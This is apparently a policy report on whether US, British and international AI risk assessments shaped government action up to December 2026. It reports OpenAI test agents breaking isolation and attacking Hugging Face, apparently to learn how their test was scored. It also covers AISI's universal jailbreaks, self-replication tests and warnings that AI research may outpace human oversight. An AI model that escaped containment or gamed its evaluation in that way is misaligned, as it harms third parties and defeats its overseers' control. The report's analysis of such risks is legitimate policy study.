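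Even with these doubts, the commission has the strongest claim to influence of the three. A clause that a commission drafted and Congress passed is much better evidence of influence than a law on the same general theme. It is unclear whether that influence made anyone safer. Critics cited by The Batch feared that promoting military AI would start an arms race like the nuclear one. If they are right, some enacted recommendations may have increased the danger.

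### The Gladstone action plan

In late 2022, the State Department commissioned a more alarming report from Gladstone AI, a four-person company founded in 2021 to advise the government on AI safety. GZERO Media's *Avoiding extinction* dates the commission to November, while VentureBeat's *Action plan long in the making provides policy guidelines* dates the start of work to October, a month before ChatGPT's release. Gladstone spoke to more than 200 people, including researchers and executives at the leading AI companies, cybersecurity experts and national security officials from several countries.

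Gladstone published its assessment, *Defense in Depth* (Harris, Harris and Beall, 2024), on 11 March 2024. The main dangers it describes are that someone will use advanced AI as a weapon and that people will lose control of the AI. Gladstone thought competition between the leading AI companies was making both dangers worse, because all of them expected or intended to build AI that outperforms people.

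WORLD's *Report commissioned by Biden administration gives dire warning about AI* explains that Gladstone did not think industry could manage these risks by regulating itself. Gladstone proposed five "lines of effort": interim safeguards, better government preparedness, more safety research, a permanent regulator and international agreements. The measures included export controls and a treaty to create an international regulator.

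The plan's first page carries a disclaimer that Gladstone produced it "for review" by the State Department and that its contents do not reflect the views of the department or the government. The press put more emphasis on who had paid for it. WORLD named the Biden administration in its headline, and Claims Journal (2024), an insurance publication, opened with the State Department's role and the phrase "weapons of mass destruction-like". Both were accurate, but a hurried reader could easily have thought the government itself was giving the warning.

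*AI Safety Action Plan*, a post on the discussion forum LessWrong, called the plan detailed, concrete and "pretty great", although the post's author had read only the summary and skimmed the rest.

Gladstone's method was better suited to finding out what insiders feared than to estimating how likely it was. People who agree to talk to a firm about AI catastrophe may be more worried than their colleagues, and outsiders can't question anonymous sources. CNN reported that some company employees had privately estimated a 4% to 20% chance of an AI incident with "global and irreversible effects" during 2024. Gladstone warned that these estimates were informal and probably biased. No such incident happened that year, but that was the likely outcome even if the risk was 20%.

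The proposals were also politically ambitious. One was to outlaw training AI models with more than a set amount of computing power. Gregory Allen of the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, told Time that the government was extremely unlikely to adopt it.

No agency is known to have adopted the plan, and Congress did not create the regulator. American controls on exporting advanced AI chips to China began in October 2022, when Gladstone was just starting, so they did not result from the plan. President Biden issued his executive order on AI, which required developers of the most powerful models to report their safety tests, in October 2023, more than four months before Gladstone published its plan. Gladstone may still have influenced the order through private briefings.

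The proposal for a new regulator also came late for Congress. The best time was probably 2023, when ChatGPT was new and legislators were holding hearings on what to do about it. By March 2024 they were eight months from an election, and the next president revoked Biden's order on his first day in office.

### The Global Catastrophic Risk Management Act

The first assessment under the 2022 act was due in December 2023. RAND's newsletter *Assessing Global Catastrophic Risk* (2024) announced it at the end of October 2024, ten months after the deadline. The Department of Homeland Security may have sent Congress something of its own in the meantime.

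*Global Catastrophic Risk Assessment* (Willis, Narayanan and colleagues, 2024) reviewed published research on six hazards and treated AI mainly as something that could make other dangers worse. For example, an AI system might give a leader a false warning of incoming enemy missiles. It might help someone design a toxic molecule, although that person would still have to make it. Attackers might also corrupt the training data for software that protects a power grid.

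Willis and colleagues gave less weight to the idea that AI could take power from people altogether. They said the chance of this happening within a century was unknowable, and they found "no compelling evidence" that it could happen within 30 years.

The two sources Willis and colleagues cite for that judgement support it only weakly. One is an article about whether AI could be conscious, but an AI system wouldn't need to be conscious to resist being switched off. In the other, researchers argue that sudden jumps in AI ability are often a product of how people measure it, but AI that improves smoothly could still become dangerous. Willis and colleagues had a stronger basis for writing that there was little evidence about AI risk of any kind, which is a reason for uncertainty in both directions.

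RAND reported estimates from two studies as a guide to what researchers believe, but gave no likelihood of its own. In a 2022 survey of 559 machine learning researchers, the median estimate of the chance of an "extremely bad" long-run outcome, such as human extinction, was 5%. In a separate study, 80 participants, many of whom had studied existential risk, put the chance of an AI catastrophe by 2050 at 5%.

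That choice greatly affects how AI compares with the other hazards. Willis and colleagues estimate that a supervolcano erupts about once in 15,000 years, which is a 0.2% chance over 30 years. If the 5% figure were right, an AI catastrophe would be about 25 times as likely. People who choose to study existential risk are probably more worried than most, but their estimate would have to be about 25 times too high for the two risks to be equally likely.

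The assessment also lists ways to respond to each hazard once it has happened. Four of the six appear here.

| Hazard | Likelihood | Response and recovery |
|---|---|---|
| Large asteroid | About once in 10 million years | Coordinated planetary defence, evacuation |
| Supervolcano | About once in 15,000 years | Evacuation, replacement resources, warnings |
| Nuclear war | Estimates for this century range from negligible to over 80% | Stockpiles of food and medicine, plans to keep government running |
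| AI | Deeply uncertain | "Not applicable" |

RAND's reason for the last entry is that nobody knows how an AI catastrophe would unfold. This makes sense for a takeover by a superintelligent system, but much less sense for the ordinary dangers in the same chapter, such as a power cut that closes hospitals or a trading failure that AI spreads through the financial system. Emergency planners know how to prepare for a long power cut, whatever causes it.

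Congress seems to have understood this. The next part of the act, in *Title 6—Domestic Security*, requires the department to add a response strategy to each of the government's main emergency plans. Planners must assume that several kinds of infrastructure have failed at once, that state and local governments can barely function, and that the armed forces are too busy to help much. They must explain how the government would meet people's basic needs under those conditions. An AI attack on the power grid could create them, so a good strategy would help even though RAND's table lists nothing under AI.

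It is unclear whether the department ever wrote the strategy, for which Congress set no deadline. The Federal Emergency Management Agency must run an exercise within a year of the strategy, and the department must report to Congress within a year of the exercise. Neither deadline starts until the department writes the strategy.

RAND's advice may have made delay easier to defend. RAND recommended that governments develop plans "when" their risk assessments have adequate evidence behind them, and it rated the evidence on AI as poor. It also told governments to adapt their planning to uncertainties that nobody can resolve, which is a reason not to wait for better evidence. Officials could still cite the first recommendation to put off the work.

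Outside government, Pielke judged the assessment "well done", but wrote mainly about its finding that climate change is not an existential risk. The assessment was written because a law required it, and there is little sign that it had any effect. The AI chapter does not seem to have changed any decision.

### The testing centre

The Biden administration founded the US AI Safety Institute within the National Institute of Standards and Technology in November 2023 to test advanced models and develop ways to measure their risks. Congress allowed it up to $10 million for 2024, a tiny fraction of what the companies it was testing spent on AI.

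In June 2025 Howard Lutnick, President Trump's commerce secretary, renamed the U.S. AI Safety Institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. He kept its work on national security dangers, such as cyber attacks and biological weapons, and also assigned it to oppose foreign rules that burden American companies. Britain had dropped "safety" from the name of its own institute four months earlier.

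No assessment had recommended the change, which followed an election and fitted what the new administration was already saying about safety rules and competition. It was also less drastic than closing the centre. Two months later, officials closed the team that produced *Global Trends*.

The administration became more interested in testing as AI systems got better at hacking. In June 2026 Trump ordered a voluntary system for the government to examine the most advanced models before release. The law firm Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord, Executive Orders* (2026) suggests he was reacting to the models' cybersecurity risks. Companies and governments had learned about those risks largely by testing the models, so short-range tests probably did more to prompt the order than any thirty-year assessment.

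Officials then kept the details private. *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren't happy* (Nolan, 2026) describes an August meeting at the White House with OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and other large developers. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026) asked the administration to publish the framework, arguing that Congress needed to see it because it was writing its own AI rules. Without the text, outsiders can't check whether the framework drew on any official assessment.

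### Hugging Face and the accord

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing for hacking ability broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data for other developers. METR investigated and found that about 1,200 agents that should have been isolated from each other had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 joined the attack, which seems to have been mainly an attempt to find out how the test was scored.

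Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July. OpenAI did not work out that its own agents had probably carried it out until 20 July, a week after the attack ended. OpenAI could still stop the agents once it knew, so the incident fell far short of the takeover that RAND had considered. But for several days OpenAI did not know what its systems had done. That was a limited loss of control, and it needed the kind of response that RAND had marked as not applicable.

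Trump still resisted regulation. In mid-September, Axios reported, he said the only guardrail AI needed was a strong and smart president. On 29 September he and the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence ("super intelligence" was the administration's new name for AI). *White House unveils 'super intelligence' executive order and industry accord* (Robles, 2026) reports that at the event Vice President Vance praised working with the companies instead of regulating them.

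In the one-page accord, each company promises internal controls on its models, a team to check that the controls work, an independent outside auditor, and a board committee to oversee them all. The companies face no penalty for breaking the promise. Baker Botts' *Recent Developments In The Trump Administration's AI Strategy* (2026) quotes Trump's description of the accord as "morally binding". The accord leaves open whether to turn the steps into law "over time".

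Trump could therefore sign the accord without changing his mind about guardrails, because the companies had agreed to build and inspect their own.

### Did an assessment lead to the accord?

The accord probably did not come from an official assessment. Crowell & Moring mentions none in its account of the accord, and the contents fit recent events better than they fit any of the three reports. The internal controls are supposed to stop models from hacking or getting into computer systems in unintended ways, which is what happened at Hugging Face. They also cover biological and chemical threats, but companies had been discussing those for years.

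The Gladstone plan is the easiest to rule out as a source for the accord, which relies on self-regulation, because the plan's central argument was that self-regulation would not be enough. RAND had listed human oversight and monitoring after release among the ways to reduce AI risk, but so had almost everyone else who wrote on the subject.

Much of what the accord contained was also already in place. Biden had obtained voluntary safety promises from AI companies in 2023, and many developers had internal safety teams. On 12 September 2026 Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, called for companies to let outside evaluators work inside them, and Sam Altman of OpenAI promised to match Anthropic's commitment to do so. At the White House, the executives offered to do things that some of them had publicly supported for weeks.

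The companies had their own reasons to want an agreement. In Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises*, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta stresses that the public needs to be confident that AI works as intended. A voluntary deal might also weaken the case for a stricter law. Baker Botts notes that Andrew Ferguson, who chairs the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), has warned against companies using safety concerns to lobby for rules that keep out competitors. The FTC is also investigating several of the leading developers.

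Self-regulation has drawbacks for the companies too. A developer that pays for audits may fall behind a competitor that never signed. Companies that meet to agree on standards also risk breaking competition law, and Crowell & Moring report that plaintiffs have already sued over an alleged agreement to slow AI development. A law that applied to everyone would reduce both problems, which gives the signatories some reason to support it.

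The attack on Hugging Face made the problem hard to ignore, and the companies had a proposal that the president would accept. Gladstone had a proposal ready in 2024, but it required a new regulator, which neither Congress nor the White House wanted. Years of official reports may have helped officials understand the attack more quickly, but nobody has shown this, and the June order suggests they were already worried about AI hacking.

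### After the accord

On 4 October, five days after the signing, Trump announced a Super Intelligence Force to coordinate federal policy. Its chair is Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, whose office had ended *Global Trends* under his predecessor. *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force' led by DNI Jay Clayton* (Carter, 2026) names Vance and the treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, among the members. *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026) reported on 16 October that the force had started work and had told AI companies to report incidents.

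The force must consult consumers, religious groups, infrastructure operators and AI companies, and then write a report on AI's risks and opportunities. The administration agreed on a response to the danger before ordering this assessment. That is understandable after an emergency, but it means the report can't have shaped the accord.

On 5 November the Justice Department set up its own task force. Engadget's *DOJ just launched something called the Super Intelligence Task Force* (2026) describes the task force's job as protecting American AI from foreign governments, criminals and fraudsters. That would help keep the technology from people who would misuse it, but the July attack came from a leading American company's own test.

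US officials made the accord more specific on 3 December, when they met the signatories and set dates. CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) lists what the companies agreed to. Congress also expects a report from a Pentagon committee on the future of advanced AI that it created in the defence act for 2026.

| Due | What | From |
|---|---|---|
| 31 December 2026 | An internal safety team, an outside auditor and an announced process for controls | The companies |
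| 31 January 2027 | Minimum standards for controls, and a first review by a board committee | The companies |
| 31 January 2027 | Report on advanced AI | The Pentagon committee |
| Mid-February 2027 | Report on risks and opportunities | The Super Intelligence Force |

These dates make it possible to check whether the companies keep their promises, which was difficult when the accord was a page of promises without dates. Some of the wording is still weak. For example, the companies "will aim to" meet the date for board reviews. Nobody has said what happens if a company misses a date.

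The Pentagon committee may not add much. The Institute for Law & AI points out that it has no dedicated staff or budget and might meet only three or four times before its report is due. The institute warns that such committees easily become box-checking exercises unless their members put real effort into them.

The US government can act quickly on a specific problem with a known remedy. The blogger thezvi reports in *AI #197* that in early December, after AI companies made discoveries relevant to the security of encryption, federal agencies and large technology companies urged a rapid move to newer methods designed to withstand quantum computers. The White House said the discoveries were not "an immediate and widespread threat". Standards for the newer encryption had existed since 2024, so officials could tell people what to do.

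Congress may go further than the president on AI. It is considering the FRONTIER Act, which Crowell & Moring says includes many of the accord's principles. Several states have already passed laws on safety plans, incident reports or audits. Engadget expects the Democratic majorities elected in November to investigate the technology companies. Amodei has published a second essay, on what AI legislation should include.

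Congress will already have a bill to amend when it receives the Super Intelligence Force's report. If the report only repeats the four promises in the accord, it will be hard to show that the report influenced anything that follows. The evidence of its influence would be much stronger if it proposed something that was in neither the accord nor the FRONTIER Act, and legislators then added it.

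## What did the British and international AI assessments lead to?

Most British assessments of AI supported decisions that ministers had already made. The closest to an exception is a letter AISI sent to the prime minister, Andy Burnham, in November 2026. The next day, he read parts of it to MPs and announced several plans. The international assessments have given governments a shared summary of the evidence, but none is known to have changed a major national policy.

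### The Bletchley summit and the founding of AISI

Rishi Sunak, then prime minister, announced the Bletchley summit in June 2023, before the Government Office for Science published its paper on future AI risks that October. Ministers had already put £100 million into a taskforce on the most advanced models in April. The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026) traces AISI to a 2023 meeting at 10 Downing Street between Sunak and the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. Sunak recalled that the pace of development was surprising "even to them".

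In *Prime Minister's speech on AI*, Sunak (2023) announced AISI on 26 October, the same week the paper came out. The taskforce became AISI, so the institute began with staff and money that ministers had committed long before the public saw the paper.

Four days later, Sunak (2023) explained the decision in a newspaper article, *Starkest warnings about AI have come from those building it*. The headline may not be his own, but it fits his account of the Downing Street meeting. Private warnings from three company heads seem to have mattered more to him than any official assessment.

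The paper may still have affected what governments said at Bletchley, because officials wrote it for the summit and ministers could read the drafts. The European Union and 28 countries, including the United States and China, signed a declaration that recognised the potential for "serious, even catastrophic" harm from advanced AI. That is consistent with the paper, which did not rule out an existential threat. But the declaration does not cite the paper, and hundreds of scientists and company executives had already signed a blunter public warning in May.

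The UK government's *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* gave the institute the task of making sure that Britain and the world were "not caught off guard" by progress in AI. The paper made a case for measuring what AI systems can do now, arguing that only governments could test for dangers to national security because the tests require very sensitive knowledge.

Other countries copied the institute, but Britain did not follow it with a law on advanced AI. Labour's 2024 manifesto promised binding rules for the few companies that build the most powerful models. LabourList's *AI superintelligence regulation is what we owe voters of this generation* (2025) criticised the government for not having introduced a bill more than a year later, and attributed the delay to "competing priorities". In December 2025, over 100 parliamentarians called for stricter rules, according to City AM's *MPs push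 for stricter AI rules as UK lags*. DSIT replied that existing regulators already covered AI and that its framework could keep up with the technology.

### Who has used the scenarios?

The Government Office for Science says departments have used its AI scenarios widely, but no department has publicly named a policy it changed because of them. The *Chronic Risks Analysis* used existing government scenarios for AI, probably the Office's 2023 set.

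The lack of a documented case is only weak evidence that the scenarios had no effect. Officials advise ministers in private, so if a team tested a plan against Take-Off and dropped it, the public would probably never hear about it. The office could settle the question by publishing two or three examples, each with the original policy, the scenario that exposed a problem and the change that followed. Without them, readers can't tell whether "used widely" refers to redesigned programmes, short workshops or something in between.

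### The International AI Safety Report

The countries at Bletchley also agreed to support Yoshua Bengio's review of the science, which became the *International AI Safety Report*. The report makes no policy recommendations. This made it easier for governments that disagree about regulation to support it, but it also left them with no policy advice to adopt or reject.

The first full edition of the report came out in January 2025, two weeks before the Paris summit for which it was written. Around sixty countries signed the summit's main agreement, a statement on inclusive and sustainable AI. The United States did not sign, and neither did Britain, which had done more than any other country to create the report. The British government said the statement lacked practical clarity on global governance and did not deal adequately with national security. Britain's refusal gives little reason to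 fault the report, since the dispute was over what governments should do.

The best documented use of the report in Britain is by Peter Kyle, then science secretary. In *Letter AI Security Institute*, he told Parliament in 2025 that the report "warns us" to consider risks "from the models themselves", as well as from people who misuse them. He wrote that the government must not ignore these risks as AI spread through the economy and critical infrastructure.

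Kyle's letter is good evidence that a cabinet minister had noticed the report and believed it, but much weaker evidence that the report influenced policy. AISI had been studying dangers from the models themselves since 2023, so the report supported work that was already under way. The main changes to the institute in 2025 were a new name and a closer focus on security, which included a partnership with the Ministry of Defence's science laboratory. The passage Kyle cited did not call for these changes. The *AI Now statement on the UK AI Safety Institute transition* criticised the shift towards security, warning that using advanced models in national security work carried serious risks of its own, partly because the models are vulnerable to cyber attacks.

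The second edition appeared in February 2026, shortly before the summit in New Delhi. The United States had backed the first edition but declined to back this one. American scientists could still contribute, and the lack of US backing did not weaken the evidence. But the report became somewhat less useful as common ground for governments, because most of the leading AI companies are American and only the US government can easily regulate them. The declaration that governments endorsed in Delhi set no binding limits on AI developers.

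### The United Nations panel

The UN General Assembly created a second international body in August 2025, a scientific panel of 40 members who must report every year on the opportunities, risks and effects of AI. Like Bengio's group, they may inform policy but not prescribe it. Their remit excludes military uses, so they cannot examine what happens when armies hand decisions to machines, one of the oldest concerns in the defence trend series. The United States and Paraguay voted against appointing the members in February 2026.

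The panel published a preliminary report on 1 July 2026, in time for the first Global Dialogue on AI Governance, which governments held in Geneva that month. The dialogue cannot make binding decisions, so the report could at most inform later negotiations.

The arrangement formally resembles the one that worked for the ozone layer, except that the ozone assessments informed a treaty that governments could tighten. There is no such treaty for AI, so the panel's findings have little to inform so far. If governments ever agree on one, the panel could become much more important.

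### What AISI's tests added

The AI Security Institute (AISI) gave ministers a series of measurements made by the government's own staff, which the scenarios and scientific reviews had not provided. In December 2025 it published its *Frontier AI Trends Report*, based on two years of tests. According to the UK Government, the best systems' success rate on apprentice-level cyber tasks had risen from under 9% in 2023 to about 50% in 2025. Their success rate on software tasks that take a person an hour had risen from below 5% to more than 40% in two years.

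The tests also covered simplified versions of AI research and of self-replication, in which a system copies itself to other computers. These are early signs of the dangers in the Take-Off scenario, so a department could use the results to help judge whether that scenario was getting closer. However, a system that does well on a simplified task may not be able to do the full one.

AISI's testers took minutes to find a "universal jailbreak", a general way around a model's safety rules, in one generation of models and several hours in a later one. But they still found a way past the protections of every system they tested.

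The report made no policy recommendations, but ministers soon used AISI's findings. *AI cyber threats* (Kendall and Jarvis, 2026), an open letter to business leaders in April 2026, warned that new AI models could do work that had previously needed rare expertise, such as finding weaknesses in software. Until then, serious attacks had depended on a small number of highly skilled criminals. The letter shows that test results reached ministers and then companies within months. However, it asked businesses to protect themselves and did not require AI developers to do anything.

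AISI's estimates also changed quickly. Its December report had estimated that the length of cyber tasks AI could complete on its own was doubling every eight months. By February 2026 the doubling time was under five months, and ITPro's *AI could soon operate without human control, Burnham warns* reports that the strongest models released since then were improving even faster. Doubling every eight months means nearly threefold growth in a year, while doubling every five months means more than fivefold growth. A company that based its security budget on the December report would have been using an outdated rate two months later.

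### The letter to the prime minister

AISI's directors went beyond test results in *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute* (de Zoete and Burnikell, 2026). The four-page letter, dated 29 November 2026, is about recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build more capable successors with little or no human involvement. In 2023, the Government Office for Science had listed this as one of 27 uncertainties about AI in 2030. AISI's directors told the prime minister that the prospect "has come a lot closer in recent months", according to The Straits Times' *Britain's Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action*.

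The evidence came from three years of AISI's research and from data that OpenAI, Anthropic and independent researchers had shared. According to a detailed summary of the letter in the business magazine Inc. Russia, Anthropic's Claude models did most of the work on 26% of the company's research tasks in August 2026, under human supervision, up from less than 1% in February. AI was substantially involved in more than 90% of the research. Anthropic had not yet seen AI develop a new model entirely by itself.

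At OpenAI, each researcher was directing AI agents that did the equivalent of almost six eight-hour workdays every day, up from about half a workday at the start of the year. In September, the agents' work would have cost about twice the researchers' pay, excluding shares, at the price OpenAI charges outside developers.

These figures measure how much AI the companies use, which is different from how much faster they make discoveries. An agent can spend eight hours on an experiment that a good researcher would never have run. The price comparison is also a poor guide to value, because OpenAI can run its own models for less than it charges customers.

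They are better evidence for the letter's other concern, that people may lose the ability to check the work. At the start of 2026, a researcher who spent a whole eight-hour day reviewing four hours of agent work could have given two hours to each hour of it. With almost 48 hours of work to review, that falls to about ten minutes.

De Zoete and Burnikell expected companies in this position to hand the checking to other AI systems. If those systems missed a mistake, it could carry over into the next generation of models, which might do the checking for the generation after that. This danger can arise once AI does more work than people can review, even if it doesn't run the whole process.

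Governments might also find out about companies' best models late. Companies increasingly use these models internally for months before releasing them, and may never release some of them. A testing institute that mainly sees models shortly before launch would then be testing them when the companies already had better ones.

The letter concluded that AI capabilities could advance faster than people's ability to oversee and control them. AISI also wrote that there was "no reliable evidence" that current safety techniques would be adequate for much more capable systems. HeadTopics' *KI-Watchdog warnt vor selbstentwickelnden Nachfolgern*, a summary of a German news report, adds that AISI knew of no method that fully ensures models act as their developers intend.

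### How sure was AISI?

AISI said it "remain[ed] highly uncertain" about the conclusion. It thought using AI in AI research could speed up progress considerably as early as 2027, but did not know when or by how much. Shortages of computing power and new training data might slow progress, as might the difficulty AI systems have in interpreting ambiguous results without help. AISI also acknowledged that many of its figures came from the developers' own internal assessments.

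That last admission matters because the developers have reasons both to exaggerate such figures and to play them down. AISI could not fully check either company's figures, but both sets show the same trend, and AISI's own tests had also found rapid improvement.

The passages that Burnham read to MPs give no probability, like most official statements on AI. But the letter specifies a mechanism and a year, which makes it more useful than most long-range reports in that respect. By the end of 2027, researchers should be able to see whether AI research has sped up and whether people are still checking the results.

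### What Burnham did with it

Burnham read from the AI Security Institute (2026) letter on Monday 30 November, at his first appearance before the Liaison Committee, which consists of the chairs of Parliament's select committees. *Burnham warns AI could cause 'significant harm' without new rules* (Lynch and Corbett) reports that he read out AISI's main conclusion, including its uncertainty. At his request, the government published the letter that afternoon, the day after it was dated.

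His language was stronger than AISI's. He told MPs that the world was at a "tipping point" where AI could become a technology that creates significant harm, though he also said that AI was not "all doom" and that he did not want to be alarmist. 10 Downing Street's *We need to draw a line in the sand* uses "tipping point" more narrowly, for the moment when AI can improve itself without human direction. AI could cause significant harm through ordinary fraud and hacking without ever reaching that point.

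Burnham announced a Cabinet committee on AI, which he will chair, and promised to put AI at the top of the agenda when Britain leads the G20 group of large economies in 2027. He wants G20 members to agree a "Manchester Compact" with four guardrails. People should be able to tell when AI is going wrong and step in. Developers should be open about risks and report incidents quickly. Independent experts should be able to check how developers manage those risks. The last is that AI should benefit the public and stay out of the hands of criminals and other bad actors.

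Downing Street's announcement also included measures that were new, old and still to come. The table separates them.

| Step | Position in early December 2026 | Could the letter have caused it? |
|---|---|---|
| Cabinet committee on AI | Announced | Possibly, though officials had one day to arrange it after the date on the letter |
| Manchester Compact | Planned for the G20 summit in November 2027 | It helped Burnham make the case |
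| Standards for AI developers | AISI to publish drafts before the G20 summit in Miami in December 2026; voluntary | AISI announced them in the letter itself |
| £500 million for AI testing and cyber defence | In the Budget | No, the Budget came first |
| Cyber Security and Resilience Bill | Before Parliament, not yet law | No, ministers introduced it in 2025 |
| Reviews of government cyber defences | Ordered | Probably not; they respond to an attack on a department |
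| National Cyber Action Plan | Due on 9 December | Unlikely, with publication so close |

None of these steps requires a company to change how it builds or tests an AI model. The bill comes closest to a binding measure, but it covers the security of essential services such as energy and water, and of the data centres and IT firms that support them. It would require these organisations to report serious attacks within 24 hours. The announcement did not mention the law on AI developers that Labour had promised in 2024.

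### The letter or the cyberattack?

Days before Burnham spoke, a cyberattack had hit the Department for Work and Pensions (DWP), which pays pensions and benefits, and the department took services offline. Burnham told MPs that payments were continuing and that there was no evidence that personal data had been stolen. He said the speed and nature of the attack indicated that the attackers had used AI tools, but investigators had not established who they were.

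He added that the National Cyber Security Centre, the government's authority on cyber attacks, had received more reports of AI-assisted attacks in November than in the previous six months combined. According to IBTimes UK's *Andy Burnham Calls for Global AI Safeguards as Risks Near 'Tipping Point'*, he gave no breakdown. Some of the rise may have come from organisations looking harder for signs of AI, but that probably doesn't explain all of it.

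The attack explains part of Burnham's response well. He ordered an investigation, a review of the lessons from DWP and a review of every department's defences. The government also promised to amend the cyber bill, but the amendment would only commit it to reviewing whether the bill should cover government services. These steps are normal after a department is hacked, and ministers would probably have taken most of them even if AISI had written nothing.

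The attack explains the rest less well. People who use AI to break into a computer system are misusing a tool that does what they ask, which is a reason to improve defences and catch criminals, but not an obvious reason to worry about AI systems that build their successors. Burnham's demand that people "must always retain control" of AI matches the letter much more closely.

But he had started before the date on the letter. On Saturday 28 November he spoke to Dario Amodei of Anthropic and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind, and asked them how worried they were about the pace of progress. He had also been talking to AISI over the preceding days. So the letter may have put in writing, for publication, a warning he had already heard and decided to use.

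Burnham's change of mind seems to have taken months. Shortly before Burnham took office in July, *Andy Burnham's AI Question*, by Manthorpe, found that he and his team did not see AI as a priority in itself. Cavanaugh and Singer (2026) wrote in his first week that he would have to balance domestic priorities against a more difficult international situation. Burnham told MPs that he "had to be persuaded" to put an AI minister in the Cabinet and was now extremely relieved that he had done so. He credited the minister, Kanishka Narayan, with greatly improving his colleagues' understanding of AI.

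Several other things happened in those months. OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face in July, and in a letter on the UK Parliament website, a select committee asked ministers whether AI companies' voluntary promises were still enough after the incident. The Bank of England had warned about advanced AI models the week before the letter. In September, Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic and accused the leading companies of gambling with people's lives. AJ Bell's *UK PM acknowledges AI "risks" as Anthropic expert warns of catastrophe* reports that Darren Jones, a former Cabinet Office minister, then called for an international treaty.

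Because so many warnings arrived together, nobody can say that Burnham would have kept quiet without the letter. He cited it, and his emphasis on human control matches it, but the third test of influence, whether the decision was already planned, gives much weaker support for the letter's role. Most plausibly, months of briefings by AISI and Narayan persuaded him that the risk was serious, the attack on DWP made November a natural time to say so, and the letter gave him an official source to read aloud. Minutes of the first discussions of the G20 plan would help to test this explanation, if the government ever releases them.

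A risk that official reports had placed in the distant future, or left out, had reached a head of government as a reason to act. The AI Security Institute's position within government may have helped. The government website lists it under the Cabinet Office, although the institute's own site still lists it under DSIT.

AISI was able to brief the prime minister over a weekend, but it did not find time to meet MPs that summer. In September, a committee studying AI and the future of the workforce complained in a letter published by UK Parliament that AISI had taken nearly two months to confirm a meeting. AISI then offered a date when MPs were away for the party conferences.

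### A harder test, solved at once

On 1 December, the day after Burnham's appearance, AISI published the result of its hardest cyber test so far. The Jakarta Post's *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (2026) describes the test as a simulated computer network belonging to a fictional company that does valuable research. AISI spent five months designing, building and securing it. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra solved the test in just over five hours without human help, and AISI said it "was solved the first time we used it". GPT-6 Astra also completed the test.

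Nobody was defending the simulated network, and AISI had removed the safeguards that normally stop the models from helping with attacks. A real company with a good security team would be harder to break into. But AISI called its findings "a floor, not a ceiling", because both models had carried out original security research of a kind it had not seen before.

The result came too late to have influenced Burnham's announcements, but it bears on whether AISI can keep doing what Sunak's government founded it to do. Progress had been faster than the institute expected. A test that takes five months to build and stops being a useful measure after its first use is a poor way to track systems that may improve several times over in a year. AISI can still learn from how a model solves a test, but it will need to build harder ones faster, possibly with AI doing some of the work. A government body would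 then be relying partly on AI to check AI, a concern raised in the letter.

### Can the G20 plan work?

Most critics of Burnham's response thought it asked too little of the companies. Stuart Harvey, who runs the data firm Datactics, told ITPro that AI developers were unlikely to let outsiders see how their systems work unless they had to. He wanted Britain to consider making transparency a condition of operating in the country. AISI wrote in its letter that developers currently decide for themselves how much risk is acceptable and that outsiders often can't check whether they keep to their own limits, which lends his view some support. But the standards AISI is drafting on monitoring models, openness about automated research and managing risk are also voluntary.

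Burnham has a practical reason to be cautious. Most of the models AISI tests are American, and a company that disliked British rules could launch elsewhere first or stop giving AISI early access. Manthorpe describes the alarm outside the United States when the Trump administration cut off access to Fable, one of Anthropic's models. A British law would be strongest if companies cared more about selling in Britain than avoiding its rules, and it's not clear that they do.

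On 2 December Sir Ed Davey, the leader of the Liberal Democrats, made a much more ambitious request, urging Burnham to "lead the charge for a global pause on superintelligent AI". Burnham answered that ministers would begin the conversation at the Miami summit later that month, according to Lynch's *AI minister says he's worried about risk of human extinction*.

In the interview that gave the article its title, Narayan said he was "incredibly worried" about the possibility of human extinction. He immediately added that he also worried Britain would depend on foreign technology companies, as it had in the last wave of technology, and said the long-term answer was to build AI in Britain. A minister can hold both views, but addressing one worry could make the other worse. A pause would make it harder for British companies to catch up, and a national effort to build advanced AI would add another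 competitor to the race.

A compact would also need the United States, whose president, Donald Trump, has dismissed such guardrails. WSOC-TV's *UK's Burnham warns the world is at an AI tipping point* reports that the American testing centre has an annual budget roughly an eighth the size of AISI's. Trump signed the voluntary accord with AI companies in September, so he might accept a compact that asked for little more than the accord does. That would be easier to agree than a more demanding compact, but it would change less.

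Companies sometimes act faster than governments. On the day of Burnham's appearance, Amodei said that Anthropic would delay the next stage of developing its latest model by six weeks to strengthen its safety. Burnham had pressed him about the risks in a call two days earlier, but no public record shows that the call affected the decision.

Time is the other difficulty. Burnham hopes to secure the compact at the Manchester summit on 27 and 28 November 2027, almost exactly a year after he read the letter to MPs. AISI had warned that AI research could speed up considerably during that year. Burnham acknowledged that the world could not wait for the summit, but he has not said what AI developers should have to do before then, apart from the voluntary standards.

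## Which ways of presenting and handling an assessment make a response more likely?

Researchers have tested how officials react to probabilities, research findings and practical advice, over periods from a few minutes to two years. The evidence is weaker for reports that look decades ahead. It comes from case studies and from a few countries where the law or the parliament requires such reports.

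### What does "likely" mean?

In March 1951, American intelligence agencies warned that an attack on Yugoslavia by the Soviet Union's allies that year was "a serious possibility". A few days later, the head of the State Department's planning staff asked Sherman Kent, one of the officials who had approved the estimate, what odds he had in mind. Kent recalled in his 1964 essay *Words of Estimative Probability* that he answered about 65 to 35 in favour of an attack. This startled the planner, who had assumed much lower odds. Kent then asked the colleagues who had agreed the wording with him for their odds, and their figures ranged from about 20% to 80%.

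They had agreed on the wording but not on how great the danger was. A similar misunderstanding occurred before the failed invasion of Cuba in 1961. According to Friedman, Baker and colleagues, American commanders privately put the chance of success at about 30%, but told President Kennedy in writing that the plan had "a fair chance of success". Kennedy thought this meant the odds were favourable.

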